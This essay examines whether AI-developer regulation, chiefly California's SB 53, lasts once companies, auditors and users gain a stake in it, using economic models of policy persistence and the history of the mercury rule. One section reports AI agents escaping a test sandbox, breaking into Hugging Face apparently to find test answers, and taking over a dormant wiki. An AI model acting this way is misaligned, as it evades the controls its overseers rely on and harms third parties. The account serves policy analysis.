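# Does regulation of AI developers last once companies and users have a stake in it?

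## The question and the rules it concerns

Regulation of AI developers means the legal duties that governments place on companies that build AI models, especially the most capable ones. Most of these duties date from 2023 or later, and many require developers to share information, such as by publishing how they manage risk, reporting serious incidents, or letting outsiders check their work. A later legislature can repeal these rules, and AI companies have the money to push for repeal and often a motive to do so. One argument is that the rules will last anyway because they create their own support. Companies spend money on complying, auditors and compliance staff come to earn their living from the rule, and users come to rely on it. Eventually, so many people would lose from repeal that lawmakers leave the rule alone.

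### A reporting duty in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are confidential. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

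If California repealed this duty, some of the companies under it might well object. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, Anthropic had backed it in its final stages and Meta called it a constructive step, according to Jacobs in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*. The critics were the lobbying group Chamber of Progress and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which feared that the law would strengthen the largest companies. In August 2026 OpenAI also declared its support, and asked the state to add a duty to monitor models during training and testing. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* treats this as a reversal, since OpenAI had opposed California's legislation in 2024, when the bill was the stricter SB 1047.

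This is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks. Anthropic supported the law before it existed, so compliance costs cannot explain that support. OpenAI's support came weeks after a grave incident of its own, and the company also hoped that state laws would become the model for a national standard. Either the incident or that hope would explain the change, even if OpenAI had spent nothing on compliance. It is also hard to see how users would miss a duty whose results go confidentially to a state office.

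Incidents that fall outside the reporting duty give some idea of who would go on reporting without it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off, inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct route to the internet. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that fetched software from outside, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the statute involve death, injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or of more than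 $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but this excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials agreed the attack fell below the threshold.

OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, though only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. It kept quiet about other incidents. According to a Reuters investigation summarised in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI officials knew in the spring that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction,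 Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of them all. By then it had made 27 such incidents public, according to the complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these claims, and a loss of control is not the same as a successful attack. OpenAI responds, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, and that the suit singles it out for something every major laboratory has found.

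In September 2026 OpenAI also set up its own reporting scheme, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour at odds with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag an incident, and internal teams then decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives targets of six business days for simple cases and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, with no fixed timetable for complex cases, which a government would most want to hear about. Other developers have been slow too. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported similar incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. So some developers would probably go on reporting some incidents, but they would do so when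 they chose, and more readily once an outsider had found out.

### Three senses of durability

California's duty can last in at least three senses. It can stay on the books, with no legislature repealing it and no court striking it down. Officials can continue to apply it by receiving the reports, reading them, and pursuing any company that sends none. It can also continue to change conduct, so that developers do things they would not have done without it. In the full sense, the duty lasts only as long as all three continue together.

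One of these can easily hold without the others. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The systems for applying it exist, including a secure portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page where developers and members of the public can file reports. How much they are used is not yet public, because the office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. In the Hugging Face case, the law was in force and officials read it correctly, but it had no effect on whether OpenAI reported the attack to the state. Effect on conduct is the hardest of the three to measure, because it requires guessing what the company would have done otherwise.

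Hollowing out means weakening a rule after its adoption without repealing it, through delay, exemptions, narrow definitions or lack of enforcement. SB 53's high threshold does not count, because it was in the law from the start, as part of a compromise after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. If the legislature had passed a broad reporting duty and later limited it to incidents involving deaths, that would have been hollowing out, and a count of repealed laws would not have included it.

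### Obeying a rule, defending it, and leaving it alone

A rule is self-enforcing if each party obeys it in its own interest, without penalties from outside. This is a much stronger condition than the companies under the rule supporting it. For example, suppose that a developer that reports its own incidents loses 3 units a year in staff time and embarrassment, and gains 1 unit in public trust. Without a law, it stays silent. Suppose also that it gains 4 units when all its rivals must report, because it learns from their failures and because none of them can win customers by hiding theirs. A law that binds everyone leaves it 2 units better off (1 − 3 + 4), so it lobbies for the law. But it would still break the law if nobody were watching, since silence saves it 2 units whatever its rivals do. In general, let *b* be what a company gains from its own compliance, *c* what it loses by complying,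 and *g* what it gains from the compliance of others. The rule is self-enforcing for that company only when *b* ≥ *c*, but the company has reason to support the rule whenever *b* + *g* ≥ *c*. When *b* < *c* ≤ *b* + *g*, the company has reason to support a rule that it would break if nobody were watching.

The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required them to. A company that would publish anyway has little reason to fight for the requirement. SB 53 also provides a small natural test of whether developers comply without the threat of a fine, because its civil penalties apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has the same duty to report incidents but faces no fine under that provision for failing to do so.

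A rule can also survive through neglect, staying in force for decades because nobody finds the time to propose changing it. Its age is then no evidence that anyone obeys it or would defend it. SB 53 has not been neglected. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of who it covers. In September 2026, Newsom ordered agencies to advise on adding loss of control to the list of reportable incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, an expert panel recommended both wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A law's survival is better evidence of support when people have considered changing it.

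### Imposed rules and voluntary commitments

The argument concerns rules that governments impose, not promises that companies make, because companies can undo their own promises. OpenAI, for example, can rewrite its September framework whenever it likes, but it cannot rewrite SB 53. KQED cites an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if it approached certain red lines. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, concludes that decisions with such consequences need enforceable standards because the companies that now make them have the strongest commercial reasons to hurry.

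California's SB 53 imposes an obligation on large developers but lets them decide much of its content. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for departing from that framework. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore lower its own standard year after year without breaking the law or needing the legislature to amend it.

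Two other states have passed laws close to California's. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to the legal news service Mondaq, Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, imposes similar duties and is the first state law to require yearly audits of large frontier developers by independent third parties, starting in 2028.

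The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is far broader. The European Commission's *AI Act* page calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk, bans some, such as social scoring, and places duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems. The Commission also runs an AI Pact, which invites companies to meet the Act's key obligations voluntarily. Colorado's AI law of 2024 covers automated decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing, and requires both developers and the businesses that use their systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed federal agencies to set standards for AI and required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to share safety test results with the federal government. It is the only executive order among these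 rules, and a later president can revoke it without Congress's approval.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting such rules to last and to go on doing good can be set out as follows.

- **Adaptation:** Companies under a rule change how they work in order to meet it.
- **Stake:** Once they have adapted, they have reason to want the rule kept.
- **Wider gains:** Users, auditors, employees and others also come to gain from the rule.
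- **Influence:** The groups that gain can sway the lawmakers who decide the rule's fate, and they do so.
- **Purpose:** The rule that survives still serves the purpose for which lawmakers adopted it.

The easiest premise to accept is that developers adapt to the rules. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit the requirements of all three states, and Mondaq advises developers to build one compliance programme for the three. It is uncertain how much developers have changed, since the big ones were already doing part of this. The evidence is inside companies, in the daily work of compliance departments and outside auditors, and in whether their routines would continue without the law.

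Most of the difficulty lies in the premise that companies have a stake in regulation, because two kinds of compliance cost give them opposite incentives. Compliance investment is money and effort that a company cannot recover if the rule is removed, such as the price of building software to detect incidents. Running cost is what it must keep paying each year to comply, such as the fee for an Illinois audit. Compliance investment may give a company an advantage over rivals that have yet to make it, and so a reason to defend the rule, while running cost gives it a continuing reason to want the rule removed. A formal model can show which incentive is stronger under which conditions, and the history of other regulated industries shows what companies did when they actually faced this choice.

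The case for wider gains depends largely on whether users have ever campaigned for a safety rule rather than for a product they like. Auditors have a clearer stake, since a law requiring audits creates paid work for them, but their loyalties are mixed. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel a soft pressure to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters.

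The most direct test of influence as an explanation is what happened to the AI rules of 2023 to 2026, along with the attempts in Congress at preemption, the displacement of state law by national law on the same subject. A rival explanation is that some rules last for a long time without organised defenders, because there are legal obstacles to repeal or because nobody pays attention to them. If these rules survive as well as rules with organised defenders, the stakes of companies and users explain rather little.

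The purpose premise is separate from the rest, since all the others could be true of a useless rule. The history of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, is its test. SB 53's purpose is fairly clear. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that later policy can use. By that measure, the law missed the most informative incident of its first seven months. The paper also warns that, because AI changes so quickly, governments that act too early may entrench policies that do not work, and the argument's supporters have to address this danger. If the other premises hold and this one fails, companies, auditors and users will all help to keep the wrong rule in place.

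## How a rule can create its own defenders

American farm programmes began as help for poor farmers and continued after those farmers had become much richer than the taxpayers supporting them. In *Policy Persistence* (working paper 1995, published 1999), the economists Coate and Morris think that the usual explanation for such bad policies lasting, lobbying by the groups that profit from them, leaves out the most important step. If farmers can organise well enough to keep a subsidy, they could presumably have organised well enough to get it in the first place. The subsidy would then exist today whatever earlier governments had done, so its earlier adoption would not help explain why it exists now.

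The same objection applies to AI rules. Suppose SB 53 is still in force in 2036 because the large developers lobbied to keep it. If they would have lobbied just as hard in 2036 for a new law with the same text, then passing it in 2025 did not create its support. Anthropic may be such a company, since it backed the bill before it passed. Policy persistence requires that adopting the rule made its lobby stronger, or its opponents weaker, than they would otherwise have been.

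### A policy that pays the firm

Coate and Morris propose that a policy becomes worth more to firms once they have spent money to take advantage of it and cannot get that money back.

The model has one firm and two periods. In each period the firm operates in one of two sectors, A or B, which can represent regions or lines of business, and it pays a switching cost *s* whenever it moves. A government policy, such as a subsidy or a price floor, raises profits in B. While the firm is in B and the policy is in force, citizens bear a cost *C*, which is larger than the extra profit the firm earns there. The policy is wasteful by assumption, because the model is meant to explain why wasteful policies survive.

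Suppose the firm earns 10 in A. In B it earns 14 with the policy and 6 without it. Let *s* be 2 and *C* be 9. At the start of period two, a policy-maker decides whether the policy will apply, and the firm can offer him a political contribution in return for applying it. He cares about the combined wealth of the firm and the citizens, and about his own consumption. The parameter gamma (*γ*) measures how much of society's wealth he would sacrifice for one more unit of his own consumption. The larger *γ* is, the smaller the contribution needed to sway him, and when *γ* is close to zero no contribution is enough.

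What the firm will offer, and what the policy-maker will demand, both depend on where the firm is when period two begins.

| | Firm begins period two in A | Firm begins period two in B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit with the policy | 14 − 2 = 12 | 14 |
| Firm's profit without the policy | 10 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Most the firm would pay for the policy | 2 | 6 |
| Total wealth with the policy | 12 − 9 = 3 | 14 − 9 = 5 |
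| Total wealth without the policy | 10 | 8 |
| Social loss from the policy | 7 | 3 |

The firm's contribution must offset the social loss as the policy-maker values it, so the policy costs the firm 7/*γ* in A and 3/*γ* in B. A firm in A will pay at most 2, which is enough only if *γ* is above 3.5. A firm in B will pay up to 6, which is enough whenever *γ* is above 0.5. If *γ* is above 0.5 but no higher than 3.5, the policy exists in period two only if the firm has already moved to B.

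The move raises the firm's willingness to pay by 4, twice the switching cost. A firm in A would have to spend 2 to benefit from the policy. A firm in B has already spent that money and would have to spend another 2 to leave if the policy ended. Moving also makes the policy less wasteful from then on, which lowers the policy-maker's price. If switching were free, history would not matter, and the policy would exist in period two whenever *γ* was above 1.25, wherever the firm was located. With a switching cost of 1, the outcome depends on history for *γ* between 0.8 and 2. As firms sink more money into a policy, the range of politicians who would keep it but would not have introduced it widens.

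The firm moves because of the policy. Suppose *γ* = 1, so that a firm in B can secure the policy in period two for a contribution of 3. If the policy is in force in period one, a firm that moves from A to B earns 14 − 2 in the first period and 14 − 3 in the second, or 23 in total. If the policy is not in force in period one, it earns 6 − 2 and then 14 − 3, or 15. A firm that stays in A earns 20 either way. The firm therefore moves only if the policy-maker adopted the policy in period one, so the policy exists in period two only if it existed in period one. This answers the puzzle about the farmers. A firm in B can afford the 3 needed to keep the policy, but it could not have obtained the policy from A, where the price was 7 and it would have paid at most 2.

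In the model, a single period without the policy can also have permanent effects. A firm that begins in B earns 25 by staying there if the policy is in force from the start. Without the policy in period one, it earns 17 by staying and 18 by leaving, so it leaves, and in period two nobody is willing to pay enough to bring the policy back. When *γ* is above 1.5, this firm stays because it expects to buy the policy cheaply later. The first period's policy therefore determines the second's for firms starting in either sector only when *γ* is between 0.5 and 1.5. Similarly, if a legislature postpones an AI rule's starting date by two years, companies may not make the investment that was supposed to give them a reason to defend the rule later.

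A policy that persists can still be harmful. At *γ* = 1 the firm gains 3 over the two periods from the policy, while total wealth falls from 20 to 8. The prospect of persistence can also prevent useful measures. Suppose the policy would bring citizens a benefit of 10, but only in the first period. If it ended then, citizens would come out 1 ahead, and the firm would lose nothing by moving to B and back. But the policy would continue, and over two periods citizens would lose 8. A policy-maker who cares enough about them will refuse it, although everyone could have accepted a truly temporary version. Ziosi and colleagues have a similar worry about governments that regulate AI too early, except that they fear the early rule will be adopted.

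Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI. The first is that only the firm lobbies, because the policy costs each citizen too little to be worth organising against. Coate and Morris concede that organised citizens would outbid the firm and the wasteful policy would fail. AI regulation has organised people on both sides, including well-funded venture capital firms and trade groups, so companies that have invested in a rule cannot count on being the only bidders. The second assumption is that voters do not react to the policy by electing somebody less willing to sell it.

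### Gains that are already in the price

A policy can acquire defenders even when it no longer makes anyone rich. Tullock (1975) observed in *The Transitional Gains Trap* that many programmes designed to help an industry leave the people in it no better off than anyone else, yet ending the programme would cost them dearly. The gains went to those who were in the industry at the beginning, and everyone who came later paid for them on entry.

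Taxi permits are the standard example. Suppose a city limits the number of cabs, and the scarcity adds $50,000 a year to the income from each permit. If investors expect a return of 5%, a permit will sell for about $1 million. The first holder, who got it for next to nothing, is $1 million richer. The driver who buys it from him earns an ordinary return on his $1 million, and loses the whole sum if the city lifts the limit. The Manhattan Institute reports that one New York permit, or medallion, sold for a similar price, $1.26 million.

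Getting out of the trap is difficult even for a government that wants to. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, argued that New York could no longer deregulate its cabs because doing so would wipe out the savings of owner-drivers. Phasing the system out would not help much, since nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value. Dublin gave established operators new licences to sell to newcomers, which in Kay's view reduced the problem without removing it. In principle, the public would gain enough from cheaper and more plentiful taxis to compensate licence holders in full. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, explains that the trap persists because nobody can credibly promise that compensation, and holders who doubt they will be paid are right to oppose deregulation.

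After Uber and other ride-hailing companies entered New York's market in the early 2010s, the price of a taxi medallion fell from more than $1 million to around $150,000 within a few years, according to *Distressed Drivers* (Jacobs, 2022). Yellow cabs still needed a medallion, but the rule no longer kept competitors out, and the holders' very strong interest in it could not prevent that. A change in technology can make a rule ineffective without anyone defeating its defenders, and this seems at least as likely in AI as in any other industry.

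Tullock's trap needs a rule that creates something scarce. California's reporting duty does not do this, because it gives developers no right they could sell and does not limit their number. A fixed number of licences to train frontier models would create scarcity, and the holders would probably defend the limit as fiercely as the taxi owners did. The trap can also apply to people who have bought nothing. In a later essay, *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, Tullock (1986) applied the idea to state universities. The first graduates of South Carolina's university gained because their degrees were rare. That advantage disappeared as more students enrolled, but closing the university would still have hurt those enrolled at the time. Someone who trains as an AI auditor because Illinois requires audits is in much the same position, even if the job pays no better than the one they gave up.

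### Learning who gains

Both theories rely on money that people have already spent. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) show in *Resistance to Reform* that a policy can become popular after its adoption without such spending, because people find out how it affects them.

In their example, 40% of voters work in a sector that a trade reform would help and 60% in a sector that it would hurt. A third of those in the second sector, 20% of all voters, would gain by moving into the first. Every winner gains 0.2 and every loser loses 0.2. The reform would benefit 60% of voters, so it would pass if people knew their own futures. But nobody in the second sector knows whether they will be in the third that gains. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, an expected loss of 0.067, so this majority votes against the reform. If a government imposes it anyway, the winners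 learn who they are, and 60% will vote to keep it.

Fernandez and Rodrik think this happened when Taiwan and South Korea liberalised trade in the early 1960s, as did Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments forced the reforms through against the wishes of businesses, which then became the reforms' firmest defenders. These cases give some reason to hope that AI companies will come round to rules they resisted, but opening up to trade made many of those businesses richer, and a duty to report one's own failures does not obviously do that.

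Voters can also stop supporting a reform once they learn how it affects them. Suppose that 30% of voters will gain 0.3 and 70% will lose 0.067, and that all but 10% of voters are unsure which group they will be in. The unsure voters have an expected gain of about 0.015, so the reform passes. Most of them then discover that they have lost, and they can repeal it at the next vote. Because voters see the effects only of reforms they pass, they may repeal one that disappoints them but never discover that one they rejected would have helped them. This favours the status quo, which for AI developers in most places is no rule.

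Ciccone (2001), in *Resistance to Reform: Reconsidering the Role of Individual-Specific Uncertainty*, objects that this leaves out what people do once a reform is in force. Some move into the sector it favours, including people who would have voted against it had they known their own prospects, and then vote to keep it. This can happen even if they have invested no money, because the new prices make that sector the better place to work. A reform may therefore gain a larger majority than it would have had if people had known their prospects from the start.

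A rule's survival is evidence of different things under different theories. It counts somewhat in the rule's favour if people tried the rule and a majority found that it suited them. If the rule lasts because of sunk investment or the price of a permit, its survival shows only that removing it would hurt somebody. OpenAI opposed California's 2024 bill but later supported SB 53, which might be a case of learning, since the company has now seen what compliance costs. But the change also fits the other explanations, and SB 53 is badly designed for learning about benefits because its reports are confidential.

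### A rule that costs the company money

The policy in Coate and Morris's model pays the firm. A safety rule usually costs the firm money, which changes the effect that sunk investment can have.

Suppose a rule requires a developer to spend 50 on building systems to detect and report incidents, and then 5 a year to run them. Ignoring interest, the rule costs the developer 75 over five years, so that is what it would save by stopping the rule from passing. Once it has built the systems, it can't recover the 50, and repeal would save it only the remaining 25. It should therefore be willing to spend much less on repealing the rule than it would have spent on preventing it. But because it would still gain from repeal, the investment weakens its opposition without giving it a reason to defend the rule.

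Sunk investment alone can do no more than this, however large it is. When a legislature repeals a duty, the company can stop complying or carry on as before, keeping any systems it finds useful. The firm in the model had to pay 2 to move back to A when the policy ended, and then earned 4 less there, but repealing a duty takes nothing from the company directly. Repeal can hurt the company only through other people: customers who trust it less, rivals who can now cut corners, or legislators who write something worse.

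Let *r* be the yearly running cost. Let *t* be the customer trust that the company would lose if the law no longer stood behind its conduct, *v* the advantage it gets from the burdens the rule places on rivals, and *w* the expected cost of a worse replacement, all per year. The company has reason to defend the rule only if

*t* + *v* + *w* > *r*.

Suppose *r* is 5, *t* is 1 and *v* is 2, and repeal would bring a 10% chance each year of a harsher law costing an extra 30, so *w* is 3. Then *t*, *v* and *w* add up to 6, more than *r*, and the company defends the rule. If it stops believing that repeal could lead to a harsher law, the total falls to 3 and it lobbies for repeal.

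Compliance investment matters indirectly, by reducing the cost a company still faces. Suppose the rule's benefits to a company are worth 30 over five years. Before adoption, the company compares them with a cost of 75 and opposes the rule. After adoption, with the investment already made, the remaining cost is 25, so the company defends the rule. This kind of policy persistence occurs only when the benefits are worth between 25 and 75. If they are worth less, the company still wants repeal, and if they are worth more, it supported the rule from the beginning.

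A rule is therefore most likely to win over its opponents when complying is expensive at first and cheap afterwards. AI rules may not fit this pattern. Illinois will require audits every year, and a developer that releases a new model every few months has to assess each one. Software for filing reports is a one-off expense, but probably a small part of the total cost.

#### What could outweigh the running cost

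Companies may defend a rule because it gives them an advantage over rivals, and this reason has the best evidence. A legal team costs about the same whether a company is large or small, so a $500,000 compliance bill can ruin a business with $2 million in revenue but is negligible for one with $200 billion. *Lobbying for Regulations*, by Macedoni and Weinberger, models how a rule with high fixed costs drives out the weakest firms and leaves their customers to the survivors. The paper also uses machine learning to sort more than 20,000 American lobbying reports by whether the firm supported or opposed stricter rules. Firms at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support them than firms at the 25th. The link was strongest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mostly fixed. In the model, firms of all sizes oppose a rule that raises the cost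 of each unit sold.

Macedoni and Weinberger also found that, among firms of similar size, those with heavy, specialised capital tended to oppose regulation, because new rules could force them to rebuild what they already owned. This complicates the idea that sunk investment leads firms to support a rule, since money spent before the rule arrives gives them a reason to resist it. Frontier developers have spent enormous sums on data centres, but a reporting duty does not require them to rebuild any.

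A regulatory burden helps a company only if it falls more heavily on the company's rivals. Grey (2017), in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, considers two identical polluters. One can buy clean technology and then lobby for a high emissions tax that only its competitor will have to pay. In some conditions the investment is worthwhile only because the firm can lobby, and the government can pass the tax only because the firm supports it. The effect weakens if customers buy much less when prices rise, since the clean firm then has a larger share of a smaller market. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, reaches a similar conclusion about climate rules, which shift sales towards the firms that can adjust most cheaply. SB 53 offers less of this advantage than its critics feared, because most small companies fall outside it and so avoid the burden that would drive them out.

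It is harder to tell how much customer trust depends on a law, because a company can keep some of that trust without one by continuing to behave well and telling people so. The law adds trust only where customers would not otherwise believe the company. Companies can also support a rule publicly as a form of advertising. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program suggests that some companies opposed the loosening of American environmental rules partly to look green to consumers. A company with that motive can benefit from being seen to support a rule even if the rule does not survive.

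A company may also defend a rule because it fears a worse replacement. Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, argues that a firm's strategy depends on how strong it thinks the pressure for regulation is, as well as on whether the rule would benefit it. A company that expects some law to pass whatever it does has reason to settle for one it can live with. *Breaking Ranks*, a 2025 article on business and climate policy, finds that the conditions for united business opposition are widespread losses, a policy that does not look inevitable, and pressure from other businesses to keep opposing it. Of the three possible reasons for defending a rule, fear of a worse replacement depends most on current politics. A change of government can suddenly remove that fear and turn the company against the rule, even though its systems, staff and running costs have not changed.

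#### Refusing to invest

All this assumes that companies invest once a rule passes, but they may foresee that investing would help lock the rule in, and hold back. Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, consider rules that work only if firms first make irreversible investments to lower the cost of compliance. A firm can refuse to invest so that enforcing the rule would be ruinously expensive and the regulator has to abandon it. In their model, an emissions tax may fail to solve this problem, but tradeable permits can solve it.

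Companies can also invest in the technology that a rule would restrict. *Market Power Is Power* (Gratton and Lee, 2026) argues that firms can use irreversible investments to make later regulation unattractive to voters, without lobbying or campaign contributions, because voters cannot commit in advance to regulate. An AI developer whose model is already running in hospitals and tax offices has something like this power. Investment does entrench whatever people have invested in, but this favours the unregulated product as much as the rule, and the product is usually in use before the rule is made.

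### Two developers and one rule

A company may defend a rule that it would break if nobody were checking, as in the earlier example of incident reporting. A game shows what happens when two developers are both in that position, and how large a penalty is needed to make them follow the rule. Each developer can be careful, by finishing its safety tests before releasing a model, or hasty, by releasing it before the tests are finished. Each cell of the table gives the first developer's payoff, then the second's.

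| | Second is careful | Second is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **First is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First is hasty** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second developer is careful, the first gets 4 by being hasty and 3 by being careful. If the second is hasty, the first gets 2 by being hasty and 1 by being careful. The first does better by being hasty either way, and the second faces the same choice, so both are hasty and get 2. Each would get 3 if both were careful, so they would both prefer that and could sincerely ask a government to require it. But without enforcement, the requirement wouldn't change any of the numbers in the table, and both would break it.

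A penalty of 2 on haste is enough to change this. A hasty developer then gets 2 against a careful rival, where a careful one would get 3, and 0 against a hasty rival, where a careful one would get 1. Both developers are therefore careful, and each gets 3. The penalty is still necessary, though it may look unnecessary because neither developer ever incurs it.

The penalty has to be likely as well as large. Haste is worth 1 more than care in either column, so the expected penalty must exceed 1, and a fine of 2 works only if the chance of being caught is above one half. If a legislature cuts the regulator's budget until that chance falls to 40%, the expected penalty is 0.8 and both developers go back to haste. This simplest form of hollowing out leaves the rule and the fine unchanged and doesn't require either developer to lobby for repeal. California's maximum fine for a failure to report is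 at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer large enough to face it, so a developer might accept the fine to avoid even mild embarrassment.

One way the developers might manage without penalties is by playing this game year after year, because each can then threaten to be hasty every year after the other is hasty once. A developer that breaks the arrangement gets 4 once and 2 every year afterwards, instead of a steady 3, so it gains nothing if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. This works only if each developer can see what the other is doing and neither believes that one decisive release will end the competition. Confidential incident reports do not help developers see what their rivals are doing, and some people at the leading laboratories probably expect such a release.

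The other way is for care to become cheaper. Suppose that after a few years under an enforced rule, both developers have built tools that cut the cost of being careful by 1.5. A careful developer then gets 4.5 if its rival is careful and 2.5 if its rival is hasty, while a hasty developer still gets 4 and 2. Care is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so the rule is self-enforcing and a government could stop checking. The developers stay careful because the tools lower the day-to-day cost of care, not because of the money already spent on them. A large compliance investment that didn't lower that cost would not make the rule self-enforcing.

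Even developers who want to keep the enforced rule may fail to defend it. Repeal would reduce each developer's payoff from 3 to 2. If a campaign to save the rule costs 1.5, it is worth funding jointly, but neither developer would fund it alone, and each would prefer that the other paid. Coate and Morris find the same difficulty when they extend their model to many firms. In some outcomes the firms share the cost and keep their policy, while in others each waits for the rest and they lose it. Frontier developers are few and know one another, which should make sharing the cost easier for them than for farmers.

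The game also assumes that the rule binds both developers. If the second developer is in another country and stays hasty, the first gets 1 while the rule applies to it and would get 2 after repeal. The first developer then has reason to lobby against the rule, although it would still prefer one that covered them both.

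## When companies in other industries defended the rules on them

In theory, a company defends a costly rule only when repeal would cost it more than compliance. Companies in several regulated industries have had to judge whether this was true for them, and they reached different conclusions. American power companies come closest to the pattern of opposing a rule, adapting to it, and then defending it.

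### Power companies and the mercury standards

In 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the mercury and other toxic pollutants that coal- and oil-fired power plants could emit. The power industry fought the limits in what E&E News' *In about-face, utilities urge EPA to keep mercury rule* calls "an epic legal battle." In 2015 opponents won in the Supreme Court, which held that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate. But a lower court left the limits in force while EPA did the cost analysis, and by April 2016 virtually every plant still running had finished installing the controls it needed.

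In July 2018, EPA was considering whether to abandon the legal basis for its air toxics rule. The Clean Energy Group (2018), a coalition of electricity companies, urged the agency to leave the rule "in place and effective" in a joint letter with the trade associations for investor-owned, public and cooperative utilities and two unions whose members work on power plants. The groups estimated that plant owners had spent more than $18 billion on compliance. American Electric Power and Duke Energy were among the companies that wanted the rule kept because they could not get their money back, according to Bloomberg Law's *We Already Spent the Money, Keep Air Toxics Rule* (2018).

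The $18 billion figure comes from the industry, and it is not clear what it includes. The 2018 letter describes it as capital spending, with operating costs on top, while EPA (2020) took it to include both. EPA also cites a consultancy's estimate of only $4.45 billion for the capital cost of the retrofits. Another consultancy put running costs at $620 million a year in 2017 and at $200 million in 2019, between 1% and 14% of the initial outlay, depending on which estimates one compares. Compliance was therefore expensive at first and cheap afterwards, and this pattern is the most likely to win over a rule's opponents.

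Many utilities had a reason to oppose repeal of the mercury rule because state commissions set their prices. A commission lets a utility recover the cost of equipment from its customers over many years if the commission considers the expense justified. In 2018, commissions were still reviewing many of the mercury controls. If the rule were repealed, someone could ask why households should keep paying for equipment that the law no longer required.

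Suppose a utility spends $400 million on controls and recovers the money from customers evenly over 20 years. After four years, customers still owe it $320 million. If repeal creates a 10% chance that the commission will refuse to let it collect the rest, the utility's expected loss is $32 million. It also gains very little from switching the controls off, since customers pay for running them too. In March 2019, the Clean Energy Group (2019) and its allies, which by then included an arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, publicly warned EPA that rescinding the rule could jeopardize the recovery of sunk costs.

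Sunk investment can therefore lead a company to defend a rule, not just oppose it less, but only if the company is still being repaid and the repayment depends on the rule. AI developers have no such arrangement, because no commission sets chatbot subscription prices. Repayment also can't fully explain the power industry's support, since public and cooperative utilities signed both letters and have no shareholders to protect. Some plants also faced similar state requirements, so they would have had to keep their controls running whatever EPA did.

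#### Why the limits survived

In April 2020 EPA concluded that regulating toxic emissions from power plants was not "appropriate and necessary" after all. It compared annual compliance costs of $7.4 billion to $9.6 billion with $4 million to $6 million in measurable benefits from cutting the toxic pollutants themselves, and gave little weight to the much larger benefits from cutting other pollution at the same time. But it left every limit unchanged, and power plants still had to comply (EPA 2020).

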